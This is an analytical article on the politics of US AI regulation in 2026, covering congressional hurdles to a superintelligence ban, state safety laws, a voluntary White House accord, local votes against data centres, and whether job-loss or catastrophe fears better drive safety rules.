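Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would face opposition at almost every stage. A federal bill usually has to get through a committee, then win a majority in the House and 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. If the president vetoes it, two-thirds of both chambers must vote to override him. Trump opposes even a slowdown, so a ban would probably need that two-thirds majority. Public support for stopping AI development is also much weaker than support for standards, so the testing programme proposed by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is more likely to become law.

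Because of the midterm results, Democrats will choose the committee chairs when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and Ted Cruz will no longer control which technology bills the Senate's commerce committee considers. Safety bills should then get more hearings and votes, but they will still need some Republican support in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

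The same obstacles make it harder for the industry to get existing state laws overridden. After the Senate rejected the ten-year limit on state AI laws, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an order can't override a state law as an act of Congress could. Overriding state laws was also the least popular proposal in the AI Policy Institute's June poll. Annenberg found that more people want the federal government to lead than want the states to, but someone can want national rules and still object to losing state rules before national ones exist.

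States have found it easier to legislate, particularly where one party controls both the legislature and the governor's office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, followed in December. Both came before most of the 2026 backlash, so that backlash can't explain them. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the governor negotiated this down to $1 million. Closer public attention might have made that concession harder.

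The main federal response to the warnings of September 2026 did not require a vote. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

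The timing suggests that the warnings contributed to the accord, but the public may not have been the main source of pressure. Leaders of AI companies had also called for a slowdown to let regulation catch up, and a voluntary agreement may have appealed to them more than a law. The accord resembles what 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac they wanted, except that companies don't have to comply.

The government can also restrict AI companies without much public pressure. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). That was nearly three months before Coxon's resignation. Officials worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons have their own reasons to act, and they may have more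 influence than voters over how the most advanced models are regulated.

### Why data centres were different

On the day of the midterms, voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centres and other developments.

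National opinion moved in the same direction. Annenberg found that the share of people opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49% in early 2026 to 61% that summer, and the share strongly opposed rose from 31% to 44%. Over the same period, the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, a change that could be due to chance.

The most important difference may be that inaction favours opponents of a data centre but not opponents of a dangerous model. A company generally needs permits, land and electricity before it can build a data centre, so opponents can win by persuading a council or local voters to refuse one of them. A company can usually train or release a model unless a law forbids it, so opponents have to overcome the obstacles to passing a new law.

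Residents also see the drawbacks of a data centre more clearly than its benefits. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) cites a March Quinnipiac survey of 1,397 adults in which 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Electricity costs were a reason for 72% and water use for 64%. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". When he explained that the centres help run services such as Netflix, some replied that those services already worked fine.

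Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, also said that Democrats and Republicans differed little in their opposition to data centres in the places that voted for restrictions. A local measure lets a Republican who dislikes data centres vote against one without voting for a Democrat, whereas a Senate race combines the choice of policy and party in a single vote.

Politicians noticed the public's concern. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, pointed out that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Both seem to have thought that supporting data centres was risky. Shapiro won but Abbott lost, so changing position didn't guarantee victory.

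The local results are a poor guide to opinion in the country. Places where a data centre is already controversial are more likely to hold a vote on one, and some of the measures were only advisory. A company that is refused in one county can also try another. Mamo warned against treating the votes as a national mandate, because some areas want the investment.

These victories do little for AI safety directly. A moratorium may slow the growth of computing power, but it doesn't require anybody to test a model. Persily thinks broader anxiety about AI influenced how people saw data centres, and Mamo heard voters complain that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. If opposing data centres is an outlet for such fears, successful local campaigns could train organisers who later demand safety rules, but they could also satisfy people who would otherwise have demanded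 those rules.

### Jobs or catastrophe?

Job loss and loss of human control can each attract a broad coalition. Labow reports about as much support for protecting workers as for keeping AI under human control, and the parties largely agreed on both. Protecting workers probably has more committed supporters, since YouGov found that many more Americans were very concerned about job loss than about extinction. It also has the support of unions, which have members, money and lobbying experience. Mamo met young union members in Michigan who feared for the careers they were just starting.

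But the job-loss coalition lacks an agreed policy. An Ipsos poll cited by Public Citizen found that almost 75% of Americans wanted the government to act to prevent job loss from AI, but the poll left open what it should do. Asked how policymakers could respond to workers' fears, Mamo said there wasn't yet a robust set of answers. He mentioned training, as well as rules on AI-related layoffs, but conceded that it would be hard to prove AI had caused a particular layoff because a firm could always blame weak sales.

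Voters do not broadly support banning automation, the most direct solution, either. In The Argument's poll, they opposed a ban in most industries, with exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing. They said they would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused the problems people fear. That support may be fragile, since Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, pointed out that the answer depends on whether people imagine receiving $15,000 a year or $50,000.

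Most of these policies would not prevent a catastrophe. Retraining accountants or paying people a basic income has no effect on whether a developer can control its systems. A tax on automation might let AI companies build anything they liked as long as they paid it. Fear of job loss leads to safety rules mainly if people want to slow AI development in general, or if politicians address jobs and safety in the same bill.

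Fear of catastrophe leads more directly to safety rules. Persily said that existing liability law could handle some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk, presumably because lawsuits come after the damage and nobody could pay for damage on that scale. He suggested testing models before release and reporting incidents. Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, wants a federal agency that can evaluate systems before companies deploy them. Such rules apply to a few large developers, so they don't have to cost most employers anything.

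A coalition built on concern about job loss could therefore supply the votes for safety provisions that specialists write. People worried about catastrophe would risk losing these provisions in negotiations, because they would be the easiest to trade away without many voters noticing. Negotiators could drop a testing requirement to save a popular job-training programme, and most of the coalition would still consider the law a success.

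### Would public pressure produce good rules?

Some critics expect public fear to produce bad laws. Kuran and Sunstein, who described availability cascades, cite Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical dump. Alarm there in the late 1970s helped produce an expensive federal clean-up law, although in their view the evidence of harm to residents was weak. Politicians might likewise respond to whatever AI story is in the news, restricting chatbots that sound menacing while neglecting a model that has no personality but helps people design viruses.

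A second worry is that politicians will do something visible that changes little. The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that governments often reassure the public with symbols while organised groups get the real benefits. AI companies have an obvious interest in that outcome. Penniman thinks some of their leaders want to tell the government to set rules but "don't really do too much". If the accord's auditors check only that each company has a safety team, the accord will fit Edelman's description. The public might then assume somebody had dealt with the problem and stop asking for a law.

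But the rules would probably be weak without public pressure too. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business is most influential when voters aren't paying attention, because politicians then rely on companies for expertise and face little political risk in agreeing with them. Technical rules about AI are the kind of subject most people ignore. Public pressure can make the details worse, but it also gives legislators a reason to stand up to the companies that would otherwise write them.

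A public scare can produce a good law, as it did in American drug regulation. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959, but his bill had stalled by 1962, when the public learned that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad. The scare led Congress to pass a version of the bill within months. The law required companies to prove that new drugs worked, even though the scandal was about a drug's safety. Its content drew heavily on what Kefauver and his staff had already prepared.

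If AI follows that pattern, the rules will depend heavily on which proposals are ready when public attention peaks. Safety advocates have testing bills in Congress and can copy state laws on incident reporting. According to Mamo, politicians have no comparable proposals for job loss. An accident with an advanced model might therefore lead to useful safety rules fairly quickly, while a sudden wave of layoffs would be more likely to lead to improvised rules.
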